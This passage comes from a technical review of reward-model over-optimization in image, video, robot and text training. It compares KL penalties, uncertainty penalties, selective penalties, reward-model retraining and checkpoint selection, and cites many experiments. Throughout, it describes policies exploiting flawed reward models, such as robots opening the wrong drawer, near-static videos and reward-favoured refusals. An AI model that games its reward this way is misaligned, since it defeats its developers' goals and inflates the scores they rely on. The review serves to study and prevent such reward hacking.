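where *C* is the largest factor by which the comparator favors any design over its frequency in the data. If *C* is 100 and the uncertainty is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The tuned generator therefore does nearly as well as any distribution the data cover well. A refined version of the bound also allows comparators outside the data, provided that the data cover the features the surrogate uses.

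The proof assumes that *g* is at least as large as the surrogate's error on every valid design. This assumption is reasonable if the surrogate's family of functions includes the true reward. But a reward model that ignores which drawer the instruction names could have a large error on an execution even when its estimated uncertainty is small.

### What the two penalties achieved

Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on DNA sequences that increase gene activity and on RNA sequences that affect protein production. They withheld the top 5% of the DNA sequences and the top 40% of the RNA sequences from the surrogate's training data. A separate neural network, trained on other measurements, supplied the ground truth. Both versions of BRAID beat the same tuning without the uncertainty penalty, and also beat two methods that steer a generator toward the top 5% of known values.

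The KL weight in these experiments was only 0.001. At that weight, a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The KL penalty therefore excluded little except designs the pretrained generator almost never produced, so the uncertainty penalty had to prevent most of the over-optimization.

The image experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic quality, with prompts such as "cat" and "dog". The ground truth was a larger aesthetic model's score, set to zero if a vision-language model didn't find the prompted subject in the image. The table follows the run with a KL penalty of weight 1 and no uncertainty penalty.

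| Checkpoint | Mean ground-truth score | Images without the prompted subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

This is over-optimization despite a KL penalty, and the formula for the optimum indicates how wrong the surrogate would have to be to cause it. If fewer than 1% of the initial images lacked the subject, raising that share to 97% at a KL weight of 1 requires a learned score about 8 points higher for such images than for images with the subject. True scores ranged only from about 5 to 8, so either the surrogate extrapolated wildly or training let the generator move further from its starting point than the formula implies. BRAID got higher ground-truth scores and mostly kept the subjects.

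BRAID wasn't strictly offline in these tests, because ground-truth evaluations were used to tune it. For the DNA and RNA tasks, every tuned generator got up to 2,400 of them, 120 at each of 20 points in training, which were used to set the stopping point and the strength of the uncertainty penalty. For images, the checkpoint was also chosen using the ground truth. Without it, someone could have chosen checkpoint 4 instead of checkpoint 2.

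How much exploitation occurs depends on the training algorithm as well as the KL weight. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares several KL-penalized methods for tuning the same image generator against a learned surrogate. An older method reached an aesthetic score of 7.80, but its images matched their prompts badly, scoring −1.69 on ImageReward, a preference model not used in training. The new method reached 7.87 and scored 1.14 on ImageReward, with about twice the diversity on one measure. It adjusts individual denoising steps, gives less weight to the early ones, and reuses earlier images. In a separate comparison across a range of KL weights, it gave a better trade-off than older methods at most reward levels.

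### Penalizing only the suspicious images

A KL penalty charges as much for a useful change as for a harmful one. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that this slows learning unnecessarily, since only images with misleading scores need a penalty. Their method compares the score being optimized with two other reward models, one for aesthetics and one for human preference. For each image, it calculates

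share of the batch it beats on the optimized score − average share it beats on the other two.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the largest gaps between the optimized score and the other scores, about 10% of each batch. The gap is the share of the batch an image beats on the optimized score, minus the average share it beats on the others. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the optimized score but only 20% and 30% on the other two has a gap of 0.70. If it beats 80% and 90% on the other two, the gap is 0.10.

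The team tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, rendering text legibly and following prompts about the number, color and position of objects. In the table, "quality" is the score from HPSv3, a preference model that was not used in training or in choosing which images to penalize.

| Training | Text accuracy | Quality | Object accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
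| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The uniform penalty prevented the loss of quality but left accuracy lower after the same number of steps. GARDO recovered nearly all of that accuracy, but the uniform penalty gave better quality on both tasks. GARDO also didn't fully prevent exploitation on the object task, where quality fell below its starting value.

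A uniform penalty doesn't always reduce the reward gain so much. *Flow-GRPO*, an older method for tuning image generators, raised the PickScore reward from 22.34 to 23.41 without a KL penalty and to 23.31 with one, according to figures in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026). Those figures don't show how long each run took, so the penalty may still have slowed learning.

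GARDO also resets the reference model to the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a limit, or after a set number of steps. This lets training continue, but it weakens the safeguard. If the penalty covers every image and training reaches its optimum between resets, the resulting distribution after one reset is proportional to π₀ exp(2*r*/β), as if β had been half as large. After nine resets, it is as if β had been a tenth as large. The reward's effect compounds, as it does in adaptive sampling without the ratio *p*₀/*q*. In practice, GARDO's quality on the text task fell from 9.75 at step 600 to 9.51 at step 1,400, while accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

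A third part of the method multiplies the reward advantage of above-average images by their visual distance from the nearest other image in the group. Without it, quality on the object task fell from 9.27 to 8.61, and diversity fell from 25.0 to 20.0. The selective penalty and the resets therefore account for only part of GARDO's improvement over training with no penalty.

He and colleagues also report that GARDO helps a generator learn things the original can't do. They trained generators on images of one to nine objects and asked for ten. The original succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 38% with GARDO, 28% with no penalty, 27% with a weak uniform penalty, and 9% with a uniform penalty four times as strong. The weak penalty made little difference at ten objects, but it reduced accuracy on one to nine objects from 77% to 56%.

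The experiments cover only images, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method is practical for video, where the additional reward models take more computation. To select the right samples to penalize, GARDO also needs the other reward models not to share the error. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both overrate wrong-object failures on the drawer task, so the gap between their scores would be small and GARDO would probably leave these failures unpenalized.

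### What developers of video generators use

For a diffusion model, developers usually measure KL divergence one denoising step at a time. At each step the tuned generator and a frozen copy of the original predict where the video should move next, and the penalty for that step is

‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²),

where μ and μ₀ are the two predictions and σ is the size of the random noise in the step. The sum over all steps is at least as large as the divergence between the finished videos, because different paths can lead to the same result.

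*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) applies such a penalty across the sampling steps so that a generator tuned to preserve a person's face doesn't exploit the reward. *KVPO* (2026), a method for generating long videos in segments, combines a KL penalty with scores for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. It also skips any update in which none of the new candidates beats a reference video.

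*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) compared training with and without a KL penalty on HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open video generator, using VideoAlign as the reward. When the reward was the average of VideoAlign's three scores, the penalty usually made the videos look better but gave worse reward results, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. Giving more weight to the prompt made the gains in both appearance and reward more stable. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same paper's two penalties on the same generator, one for distance from the initial generator and one for distance from the previous version. Their combined weight adjusts automatically during training.

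Other developers use no penalty at all. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, tuned the small open generator Wan2.1 without one by default. Their method can include an *anchor*, which penalizes the squared difference between the tuned and original generators' predictions and works much like a KL penalty. Without the anchor, the tuned generator scored 84.37 overall on the benchmark VBench. The best anchored version scored 84.17 overall but did better on the part that measures fit to the prompt (78.9 compared with 76.3).

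That anchored version used *classifier-free guidance*, in which a generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference. Anchoring to the original generator without guidance didn't improve fit to the prompt, so which behavior the anchor preserves may matter more than how strongly it limits drift. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for images, proposing to preserve the original generator's guidance-related behavior instead of simply limiting drift.

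The choice of reward had a much larger effect than the anchor. The next table compares three rewards, apparently all without an anchor. "Moving videos" is VBench's dynamic degree, the percentage of videos with substantial motion.

| Reward | VBench overall | Moving videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial generator, without guidance) | 76.0 | 54.2% |
| VideoAlign | 71.0 | 2.8% |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 replacing its visual-quality score | 80.4 | 5.6% |
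| The second mixture plus a measure of movement | 84.1 | 75.0% |

Tuning against VideoAlign nearly eliminated motion, even though VideoAlign includes a score for motion quality. The second mixture reduced motion almost as much while raising the overall benchmark score, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. Choi and colleagues fixed it by adding a reward based on *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. They didn't report whether an anchor would have preserved motion with the first two rewards.

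### Where a KL penalty gives little protection

A KL penalty would probably not have been enough, because 46% of the initial generator's videos already had little motion. If an outcome has initial probability *p*, a generator trained to always produce it incurs a penalty of at least β log(1/*p*). The table gives this minimum for several outcomes, in multiples of β.

| Outcome | Initial share | Cost of making it universal |
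|---|---|---|
| Video with little motion | 46% | 0.8β |
| Opening the correct drawer | 17.2% | 1.8β |
| Opening the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 2.0β |
| A 1-in-1,000 exploit | 0.1% | 6.9β |
| A 1-in-1,000,000 exploit | 0.0001% | 13.8β |

The figure for little motion treats all prompts alike. If some prompts almost always produced motion at first, eliminating it would cost more.

A KL penalty helps against the last two outcomes because it can outweigh even a perfect reward-model score for a bizarre output. But it penalizes opening either drawer about equally, since the difference of 0.2β is small compared with the penalty for either change. A larger β would hold back successes as much as failures, which fits what Luo and colleagues found: gentler optimization only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. A developer who has labeled the initial policy's executions can calculate these penalties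 before training and see which failures they can deter.

Conditioning on the reward model's training data has a similar weakness. If the data contain many executions like the wrong-drawer failures and the model gives them a high success probability, both factors in their weight are high.

A KL penalty limits distance from the initial policy, which can also be a poor proxy for distance from the reward model's training data. Suppose a reward model learned mostly from smooth, successful demonstrations, and the initial policy is clumsy. As the policy improves, it moves closer to those demonstrations and its scores may become more reliable, but the KL penalty discourages this movement. By contrast, *HPSv3++* (2026) notes that as a generator improves, its outputs move away from the reward model's training data and the scores become miscalibrated. A KL penalty slows this drift only by slowing all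 change.

Data-regularized diffusion RL (DDRL) uses real data as its reference instead of the initial generator. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), DDRL penalizes KL(*p*_data ‖ π), which reverses the usual order of the two distributions. If half of a generator's outputs still match the real data and the other half are an exploit that never occurs in the data, DDRL's divergence is log 2, or about 0.7, however strange the exploit is. The usual divergence, measured from an initial generator that matched the data except for producing the exploit once in a million samples, would be about 6.2. DDRL is therefore better suited to preserving the variety of the real data than to excluding new exploits.

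None of these penalties limits distance from the reward model's own training data. BRAID's last-layer calculation could provide such a limit for video. A developer with access to that data would run it through the reward model once, store a summary of the last-layer features, and penalize executions whose features the data covers poorly. This would take little computation, but like conservative training, it couldn't distinguish the two drawers if their features were nearly the same.

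## Retraining the reward model as the optimizer moves

A developer can let the optimizer move away from familiar examples and retrain the reward model to keep up. Many developers freeze the reward model instead. *Large Reward Models* (2026) keeps its robot reward models fixed throughout policy training, and *PAKT* (2026) trains a success classifier on about 4,500 labeled frames per task, then freezes it before policy training starts.

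A frozen reward model suits the distribution of outputs it was trained on, but the optimizer soon shifts that distribution. More labels from the original distribution don't necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy, the fitted reward model is generally not the best one available for a later policy, unless the model is flexible enough to be correct on every input.

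When the optimizer's outputs shift, a developer can retrain the reward model with more weight on the old labeled examples that resemble the new outputs, or buy labels for the new outputs.

### Reweighting the old labels

Fannjiang and Listgarten call the first approach *autofocusing*. They describe design as a game between the search model, which is a distribution over designs, and the surrogate. The search model changes to raise the predicted probability of meeting the target. The surrogate changes to reduce the average difference between the predicted and true probabilities over the designs the search model now produces. When this difference is small, the predictions are trustworthy, though the designs may still be poor.

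Nobody can compute the gap without the ground truth, so the method reduces an upper bound on it. If the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of values averages at most ε over the search model's designs, the gap is at most √(ε/2). Each round has three steps:

1. Update the search model using the current surrogate.
2. Give each measured design *x*ᵢ the weight *w*ᵢ = *p*_search(*x*ᵢ)/*p*_train(*x*ᵢ), its density under the search model divided by its density in the training data.
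3. Refit the surrogate to maximize the average of *w*ᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ is the measured value.

Suppose the true value of a design is again *x*(2 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 1, and 100 measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A straight line fitted to all of them has a slope of 1, which wrongly predicts large gains beyond the peak. If the search has moved to designs between 0.9 and 1, refitting the line to only the measurements in that range gives a slope of 0.1, which correctly predicts that little improvement is left.

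But only 10 measurements lie in that range. If each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the slope rises from about 0.02 to 0.55, and the fitted slope has roughly a 43% chance of having the wrong sign. Fitting the upper half of the data would be a compromise, with a slope of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.05.

The *effective sample size* measures how much information the weights leave:

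(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

Suppose 10 of 100 clips each have a weight of 10 and the other 90 each have a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 109 and their squares to 1,000.9, so the effective sample size is 109²/1,000.9, or about 12. The refit is about as noisy as one based on 12 equally weighted clips.

Raising every weight to a power α between 0 and 1 makes the weights more even. With α = 0.2, the effective sample size in this example rises to about 87, but the ten relevant clips' share of the total weight falls from 92% to 22%. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training. A designer can also skip the refit when the effective sample size is too small, or use a search that stays near the data, such as the conditioning method from the previous section.

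### What reweighting has achieved

Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing on the design of superconductors, which superconduct only below a critical temperature. They fitted a model to 21,263 real materials and used its predictions as the ground truth. They then trained the surrogate on simulated materials resembling the 80% of real ones with the lowest critical temperatures. The table gives the median ground-truth critical temperature, in kelvins, of the designs each surrogate rated highest, averaged over ten trials with α = 0.2.

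| Search method | Fixed surrogate | Autofocused surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| The same without the density ratio | 57.0 | 78.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 |
| Feedback method, which keeps some earlier designs | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 42.1 | 50.2 |

Autofocusing improved all six methods but helped CMA-ES least. CMA-ES moved so far from the data that the surrogate's typical error was still about 9,500 kelvins after refitting. Reweighting can't supply information about a region with no measurements. In a separate one-dimensional test, autofocusing helped most when the data were moderately informative, and little when they already covered the best designs or hardly reached them.

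Ackermann and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models for text. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy was more likely to write. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges to compare the policy's summaries with reference summaries.

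| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 59.6% |
| Fixed reward model, KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| One refit, KL reference moved | 68.6% |
| Two refits, KL reference moved | 71.7% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and moving the reference explains most of the gain from the first refit. The weights were also almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a million times as likely relative to another would have received at most 1.4% more weight. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training a new reward model, whose errors differ from those the policy had learned to exploit. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a text reward model to the current policy's answers without new labels, and reports faster policy training.

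Neither experiment used video. Computing the weights for video requires the same densities that make conditioning hard to apply. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest using a classifier to estimate the density ratio instead. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of old clips and current executions gives a clip probability *p* of being current, the estimated weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). However, a classifier could easily distinguish a simulated drawer from most of Robometer's training recordings, so few old clips would get a useful weight.

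Reweighting is more promising for a small scorer trained on the initial policy's own executions. Suppose a developer has labeled 512 drawer executions and weights each outcome by its predicted growth under the KL formula. With the mean scores from the earlier table, the effective sample size is about 420 at β = 0.5, 165 at β = 0.1 and 95 at β = 0.01. The real figures would be lower because scores vary within each outcome. The scorer could still learn from the 72 wrong-drawer openings among those executions, but no weighting can teach it about a behavior that appears in none of the 512.

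### Buying new labels

In design, an experimenter fits a surrogate, measures a batch of proposed designs, adds the results to the data and repeats. According to Kim and colleagues, experimenters usually choose designs with both high predictions and high uncertainty. Uncertain designs are worth testing while measurements remain, but a purely offline search has reason to avoid them. Once the measurement budget is used up, an offline method can choose the final design from all the data collected.

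*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument for reward models. It treats the optimized policy as an adversary that finds the current reward model's largest exploitable error, and recommends collecting new human preferences where that error occurs. For video, the policy has already produced the executions, so labeling them is the main expense.

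The easiest labels to get come from sensors or a simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that early large-scale robot data collection concentrated on grasping because a robot can detect whether it is holding something. If a simulator provides reliable labels, a developer can usually train the policy on them directly, so retraining a visual model on them is more useful if the model will later score real robots. In *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), people grade real executions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and task milestones determine the grades for simulated executions on the same scale.

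Choosing which executions to label is harder. Disagreement between reward models would be a poor guide on the drawer task, where Robometer and RoboReward-8B both overrate the wrong drawer. The highest-scoring executions are a better place to look for exploitation, but labeling only those would miss successes that the model underrates. Adding a random sample would include some of those successes and show how often each failure occurs.

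Another option is to request help only when a model predicts failure. *Physical AI* describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that does this for groups of robots and sends fewer requests as the policies improve. This saves labor, but requests would also become rarer if a policy learned to fail in ways the predictor misses. A few random checks would help distinguish the two cases.

### Refreshing a visual reward model

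*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) retrains a success classifier while a real robot learns. The robot gets its reward when a supervising operator presses a button to confirm success, or when the classifier's success probability stays above a high threshold for several consecutive frames.

Frames that an operator confirms as successes become positive training examples, and the rest form a pool of provisional negatives. Unconfirmed frames enter this pool even if the classifier rewarded them, so the classifier can't reinforce its own false successes. If the classifier rewarded the robot for opening the wrong drawer, for example, the unconfirmed frame could be used as a negative example. But a real success also becomes a negative if the classifier responds before the operator does. The classifier therefore learns to predict confirmation, so its scores rank frames by success only if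 operators confirm all kinds of success equally reliably.

The tests covered six tasks on two types of robot under changed lighting. The updated classifier recovered its agreement with the operators after each change, while a frozen one still matched them poorly. This shows that retraining can correct for a new scene, but the tests weren't designed to measure exploitation.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, compared frozen and refreshed reward models under optimization. They trained the small video generator Wan2.1 against a reward model that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a video without decoding it into pixels. With no other restraint, the frozen model's score reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Continuing to train the reward model on reference videos slowed this deterioration considerably.

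The refresh used existing preference pairs and no new human labels. For each prompt, it trained the reward model to score the preferred reference video above both the less-preferred one and the generator's latest sample. The reward model received ten such updates for every generator update.

| Training | Step | Videos with substantial motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial generator | 0 | 68.1% | 67.9 |
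| Frozen reward model | 1,000 | 27.8% | 64.2 |
| Refreshed model alone | 300 | 89.7% | 63.8 |
| Refreshed model alone | 750 | 19.4% | 62.1 |
| Refreshed model with a cap and an anchor | 600 | 86.7% | 64.4 |

On its own, refreshing the reward model increased motion at first but then led to nearly static videos. The full method adds a cap, which stops rewarding the generator for a higher score once its sample scores as well as the preferred video. It also adds an anchor that pulls the sample's internal features toward that video's. In runs from a shared checkpoint, 56.9% of videos had substantial motion with neither addition, 69.4% with only the cap, and 82% to 85% with both.

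The cap and anchor therefore deserve much of the credit. Su and colleagues report no run that combined them with a frozen reward model, so it is unclear how much the refresh contributes. The full method's last result is also from step 600, before the point where the slower unanchored run had collapsed. The refresh always marks the generator's sample as worse than the preferred video, so it would penalize a sample even if people liked it better.

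### Evidence from repeated human-style labeling

Neither of these visual experiments collected judgments of newly discovered exploits and compared the retrained reward model with a frozen one. The closest evidence comes from text. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling, reward-model training and policy optimization. In each round, a larger reward model simulated human comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

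In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that point. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained throughout.

Reward models trained on labels from all rounds did better than those trained on the newest labels alone. They also beat models trained on a fixed-size sample from every round, so part of the advantage probably came from having more data. Restarting the policy from its initial version each round was the most reliable approach. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimization, even with a better reward model.

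### Costs of a changing reward

Retraining also disrupts the policy's learning. PPO trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict the policy's future reward, and those predictions become outdated when the reward model changes. Ackermann and colleagues reset this network at each refit. They got better results refitting every 100,000 samples than every 50,000 or 25,000, probably because the value function needs time to recover. In *EvoHIL*, the robot's stored experience keeps its original rewards, so later training mixes scores from several versions of the classifier.

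Scores from different versions of the reward model aren't comparable. They may rise because later versions score the same clips higher rather than because the policy improved. Rescoring one fixed set of clips with every version would help separate these two effects.

A reward model can also forget failures it once recognized, and a policy may then return to them. Keeping old labels in the training set reduces this risk. Zhang and colleagues also penalize changes from the original classifier's outputs, change the deployed classifier gradually, and accept an update only if the updated classifier performs well enough on held-out examples. This test protects against forgetting only if the held-out examples include the earlier failures.

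A repaired reward may stop working as training continues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired rewards to train new policies from scratch. Most of the results held up, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance worsened when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training the new policy for about as long as training ran during the repair.

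Labeling with another model saves human time but can repeat the same mistake. Liang and Lin warn in their survey that a reward model trained on another model's judgments inherits that model's errors. For example, using RoboReward-8B to relabel drawer executions for Robometer would reinforce the error the two models share. In Ackermann and colleagues' text experiments, a method that retrained on synthetic labels did worse than a fixed reward model in three of four comparisons, though some of its runs were shorter.

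*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes a compromise for language models. It gets true labels for some examples, uses the model's own labels at lower weight where they seem reliable, and drops the rest. For video, this would work only if the reliability estimate could detect confident mistakes, as in the wrong-drawer example.

### Dividing a fixed label budget

None of these experiments tests how to divide a fixed number of labels between the start of training and later rounds. Wolf and colleagues come closest, but they didn't compare four rounds of 1,000 instructions with labeling all 4,000 at the start. Their results support repeated labeling but don't show that it works better than collecting the same number of labels at the start.

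The best split between early and late labels probably depends on how common harmful failures are at the start. Using all 400 labels on the initial policy's drawer executions would find about 56 wrong-drawer openings, so waiting would gain little and would give the policy time to learn the mistake. But if a failure occurs once in 1,000 executions, 400 initial labels have only a 33% chance of including it. If training then raises its frequency to 10%, 100 later labels would include about ten examples.

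Pooling the rounds also limits the noise from reweighting. If a fraction *a* of the pooled labels comes from the current policy, and each weight is the current density divided by the pooled density, no weight can exceed 1/*a*. The effective sample size is then at least about *a* times the total number of labels. With 300 old labels and 100 new ones, the weights are at most 4 and the effective sample size is at least about 100. Adding the old labels therefore reduces the effective sample size very little, if at all, and can increase it considerably when the policy has changed little.

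For the drawer task, a reasonable but untested plan is to use 200 labels before training to find and correct common failures, then 100 in each of two later rounds. The first later round should come early, since an over-optimized policy is hard to recover. Each later round could split its labels between random executions and the highest-scoring ones. Any labels meant for the final evaluation should stay out of retraining. If the first 200 labels reveal a serious failure, it makes sense to use some of the remaining labels on it before training begins.

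## Deciding how far to optimize and measuring what was gained

However a developer divides the labels, they have to decide when to stop training. The reward model's score is a poor guide because it usually keeps rising after ground-truth performance has stopped improving. The first careful measurements of this effect come from language models.

### A curve that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large model, optimized a language model against each smaller one, and treated the large model's score as the ground truth. This gave them far more labels than they could have afforded to collect from people.

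Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one. When the team chose the best of *n* answers, the gain in ground truth followed

gain = *d*(α − β*d*).

When they trained with PPO, it followed

gain = *d*(α − β log *d*).

α sets how quickly the ground-truth score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the reward model's size and training data. The team proposed the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

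Best-of-*n* selection has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks where α − 2β*d* = 0, at *d* = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or roughly 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence | *d* | Gain | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 84% |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 96% |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 100% |
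| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 96% |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer unsure where the peak is loses little by stopping early. Stopping at about a tenth of the ideal number of candidates gives up only 4% of the gain.

The PPO curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), which is much harder to locate. With the same coefficients, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 3,000, but raising β from 0.20 to 0.22 moves it to about 1,200. Developers don't know α and β in advance and have to fit them to checkpoints with known ground truth, so the formulas can smooth noisy measurements but can't replace them.

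KL divergence also can't be used to compare different methods on a common scale. PPO moved much further from the initial model than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one could be far too tight or too loose for the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the ground-truth score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

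The fall in ground truth is informative in itself. Suppose a score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The expected share of any rise in the score that is real is then

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors).

Errors of this kind, which produce the optimizer's curse, can slow improvement in the ground truth but never reverse it. When the ground truth falls while the score rises, the reward model must have some other kind of error.

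*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits language models tuned directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments served as the ground truth.

### How much optimization the labels can support

More training data should allow more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much. In their model, the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer who has *M* comparisons and allows a KL divergence of *K* can gain at most

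σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the probability that an answer from the training data is relevant to a new prompt. Once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*), further optimization can't raise this limit.

If *p* is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3σ. A million comparisons support a KL divergence of about 9.9 and a gain of at most 4.5σ. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit on the gain by only about 37%.

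Aouad and colleagues tested the law on text, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed the square root of log *M* closely (*R*² = 0.992), but it followed log *M* almost as well (0.990). They used best-of-*n* selection and reweighted sampled answers, but didn't train any policies.

Nobody has tested the law on video, and *p* is hard to estimate. For VideoAlign's 182,000 pairs, the law would allow a KL divergence of 12.8 if every training video were relevant to every prompt, but only 5.9 if one in a thousand were. That range is too wide to set a stopping point. The law is more useful as a warning that adding more labels of the same kind brings quickly diminishing returns.

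### What images, video and robots add

The BRAID image experiment and the video generator tuned against VideoAlign showed the same rise and fall with visual rewards. Neither experiment fitted a formula like those above, so developers can't take coefficients from them.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found cases with no useful peak. The researchers trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. As the smallest model trained on it, the reward rose while a separate judge's ratings fell, ending 0.98 points lower on a 10-point scale. A model 16 times as large did better, but 55% of its answers were worse than before. The judge was a larger model from the same family, so it may share some of the trained models' blind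 spots.

To look for exploitation, Yao and colleagues take the answers that earned a higher reward than the initial model's answer to the same question and measure the share that the judge identifies as exploiting the reward. If this share is higher than the share among all answers, the reward gains are concentrated in answers that exploit the reward. This doesn't prove that training caused the exploitation, because the initial model's answer might have exploited the reward too.

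Comparing outcomes on the same starting scenes before and after training avoids that ambiguity. Luo and colleagues did this with their second initial policy for the drawer task. The table shows how many outcomes changed over five runs of 512 executions each, for training on Robometer alone and on Robometer's score multiplied by the success classifier's output.

| Before → after | Robometer | Robometer × classifier |
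|---|---|---|
| Other failure → success | 302 | 422 |
| Other failure → wrong drawer | 189 | 133 |
| Success → wrong drawer | 45 | 19 |
| Wrong drawer → success | 50 | 83 |

The success rate can't reveal this problem, because it rose with both rewards. A developer who trains until success stops rising would let the robot open the wrong drawer more and more often. In the earlier calculation for different values of β, wrong-drawer openings reached 37% while success was still rising.

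To choose when to stop training, the developer has to decide how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose a success is worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a wrong-object failure −*c*. In simulation, training the first initial policy on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 10.9 points, so it was worthwhile only if *c* was below about 0.94. On the real robot, the increases were 6.7 and 15.9 points, so *c* had to be below about 0.42. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, *c* is 1, and on this evidence it would have been better not to train the policy on Robometer.

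### Choosing a checkpoint

The most direct way to choose a checkpoint is to label some executions from each one, using the same starting scenes, and plot the success rate and the rate of each serious failure. With 100 labels and a true success rate of 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a small difference between checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better. The top of the curve can also be quite flat, so the earlier of two similar checkpoints is usually safer.

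Picking the checkpoint with the best measured result brings back the optimizer's curse. If five checkpoints are equally good and their measurements are independent, the one with the highest measurement will look about 5 points better than it is. The final figure should therefore come from new executions not used in the choice. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding beforehand to report the policy from the fortieth and last round.

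Some design methods can decide when to stop optimizing without any ground truth. Trabucco and colleagues optimize against their conservative models for 50 steps, the distance that the models' training covered. Training an ordinary video reward model doesn't set such a distance, so stopping after a fixed number of training rounds would be arbitrary unless experience with similar tasks supported it.

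### Watching a second scorer

Chemists who design molecules have tried using a second learned scorer to decide when to stop optimizing. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz et al., 2019) drew attention to failures that the usual measures of molecule generators miss. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes and repeats the test with a second scorer.

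The test starts with a set of molecules that chemists have labeled as active or inactive against a biological target. It splits the set into two halves and trains three classifiers of the same type:

1. The optimization model learns from the first half, and the search tries to raise its score.
2. The model control learns from the same half but starts from a different random seed.
3. The data control learns from the second half.

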